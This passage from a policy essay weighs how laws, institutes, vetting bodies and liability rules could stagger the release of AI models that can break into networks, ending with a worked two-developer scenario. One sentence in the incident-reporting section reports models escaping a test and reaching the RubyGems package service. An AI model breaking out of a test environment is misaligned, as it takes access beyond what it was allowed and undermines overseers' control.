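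The text partly supports each side. An accidental break-in is hardly a planned test in real-world conditions, but the exclusion presumably assumes that tests stay in the laboratory. A ruling may come fairly soon. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission could open formal cases in December or January.

Under a restricted release, supplying a model to a European company for its own use probably counts as putting it on the EU market, even if the company pays nothing. A developer that gave its model only to American partners would have a better claim to be outside the EU AI Act. If the courts read the exclusion broadly, developers would have a small incentive to give European defenders access last.

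The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, but they don't yet do so reliably. OpenAI didn't report an incident in May in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also answer a complaint by saying it has shut the model down and moved to another one.

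### Britain and international arrangements

Britain has relied on expertise more than legal powers. AISI has tested models with their developers' cooperation, and its published results have influenced how outsiders judge Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. This arrangement can quickly produce a common test, but a developer that dislikes the result can release the model anyway.

Other countries are building similar bodies. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments set up a network of AI safety institutes to share information about evaluations, and 16 companies signed safety commitments, according to Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. LawAI reports that Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to create its own institute as part of that agreement. Amodei also mentions a hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

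None of these arrangements sets a release date. Shared test results could be their most useful contribution to staged access. If the British, German and American institutes accepted one another's findings, a developer would take one test instead of three, and governments would have an agreed way to tell when a foreign open-weight model had caught up. The British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 was a small version of this.

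### Vetting defenders once

A bank that wants models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now has to satisfy three sets of rules. An independent body could instead check the bank's identity, security and authority to test its own systems, then issue a single credential that all three companies accept.

An independent body would help make access decisions fairer, because it wouldn't sell models or own shares in the applicants. It could also take the time to judge unusual cases, such as a volunteer who maintains vital code but has no company. For the most dangerous models, it could run the model itself, attack members' systems with their permission, and give them only the results.

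Concentrating the decision in one body has drawbacks. A stolen credential might work with every developer, and a mistaken refusal would bar the applicant from all of them. US courts can also treat a joint refusal to deal with somebody as an illegal boycott, so a security company that the body rejected might sue under competition law. Published criteria and a quick appeal would protect both the body and the applicants.

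A vetting body could give defenders early access to an open-weight model before its parameters are public, as Z.ai did for selected security partners. Once the parameters are public, the vetting body has no role.

### Liability and safe harbours

Liability rules leave the release decision to developers and make them pay damages if they were careless. American courts treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive proof. If most developers vet the users of their most dangerous models, one that doesn't will find it harder to defend itself after an attack. A market precedent could gain legal force this way without a new statute.

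Victims would still have trouble proving their case, because they would have to show which model the attacker used and that the attack would have failed without it. The criminal's own choice to attack also gives the developer a defence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, makes some claims easier, but only for individuals, not for companies such as a hacked utility. Gori notes that under the directive, a manufacturer can argue that its product left its control against its will. For an AI agent, a court might ask what the developer had done to prevent that.

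A safe harbour protects developers from liability if they take specified precautions, so its value depends on what those precautions are. The Illinois bill would have protected developers that published safety reports, rewarding paperwork more than careful release. A better version would require an outside test, early access for vetted users and a minimum period before public sale.

Either approach is hard to apply to open-weight models. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, and plaintiffs may be unable to collect a judgment against a foreign developer with no local assets. Strict liability would fall mostly on domestic developers that publish their models, some of which are small and useful to defenders.

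### One model under six sets of rules

Suppose developer A finishes a model that can break into hardened networks, as GPT-6.2 Astra can. A gives it to vetted defenders in week 0 and wants to keep it from the public for 12 weeks. Its rival, B, is expected to have an equally capable model in week 8 and wants to sell it immediately.

The weekly success rates in *The Oracle's Gambit* allow a rough estimate of the chance that a defender with Mythos Preview ships a patch within four weeks. The defender has to find the flaw, write the patch and test it, each at the first attempt, and then spend the fourth week shipping it. The probability of this is 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.37, or about 4%.

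| Weeks with the model | Chance that a patch for one flaw has shipped |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 8 | 42% |
| 12 | 75% |
| 24 | 99% |

The rates are AI-generated estimates, so the pattern is more reliable than the figures. B's decision in week 8 falls in the middle of the most productive period.

Under **company policies**, B makes that decision. If B trusts its safeguards, it sells in week 8, and A has little reason to wait until week 12. Defenders then keep some of their advantage only if the safeguards work.

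**A shared standard** would have both companies wait until week 12, provided that B joined and kept its word. B would give up four weeks of sales. If the companies had agreed on the date between themselves, the agreement could also lead to a lawsuit.

**Government testing** for 30 days per model would let A release in about week 4 and B in about week 12. Although the procedure is the same for both, A could have the market to itself for eight weeks, which rewards it for being first. If A releases as soon as it is allowed to, defenders get only four weeks to prepare.

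**Licensing** can produce the same result if each licence has its own 12-week waiting period. A would go public in week 12 and B in week 20, but B's last eight weeks of waiting would protect hardly anyone, since A's equally dangerous model would already be on sale. A better law would set a single waiting period for the ability, starting when the first model passes the test and ending on the same day for every equal model. Both companies could then sell from week 12. The drawback is that A would lose its lead while B catches up, which might tempt A to hide how capable its model is. Mandatory testing would make that harder.

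**An independent vetting body** could save defenders time by vetting them before A's model exists, though it wouldn't change either release date. Without early vetting, a defender who waits two weeks for approval (Anthropic's target for Red Team Access) has only six weeks with A's model if B releases in week 8, and the chance of shipping a patch falls from 42% to 20%.

**Liability** would make B's lawyers ask how it would look to sell something that A considered too dangerous to sell. A safe harbour for companies that wait until week 12 could persuade both to wait until then, if each valued the protection more than the lost sales. A company with few assets, or one confident that nobody could trace an attack to its model, might still sell early.

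Only a statute can reliably hold both developers to the same restriction period, and it must tie that period to a model's offensive capability. A shared standard or a safe harbour might also work if the companies cooperate. The statute needn't license every model. It could require large developers to run a common test for that capability, restrict models that pass it for 12 weeks, and let a vetting body handle access in the meantime.

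If B is a foreign company that plans to publish its model's parameters, none of the six options would restrain it. A regulator could then only end A's restriction on the skills that B's model has matched, and defenders would have eight weeks to fix the most important flaws.
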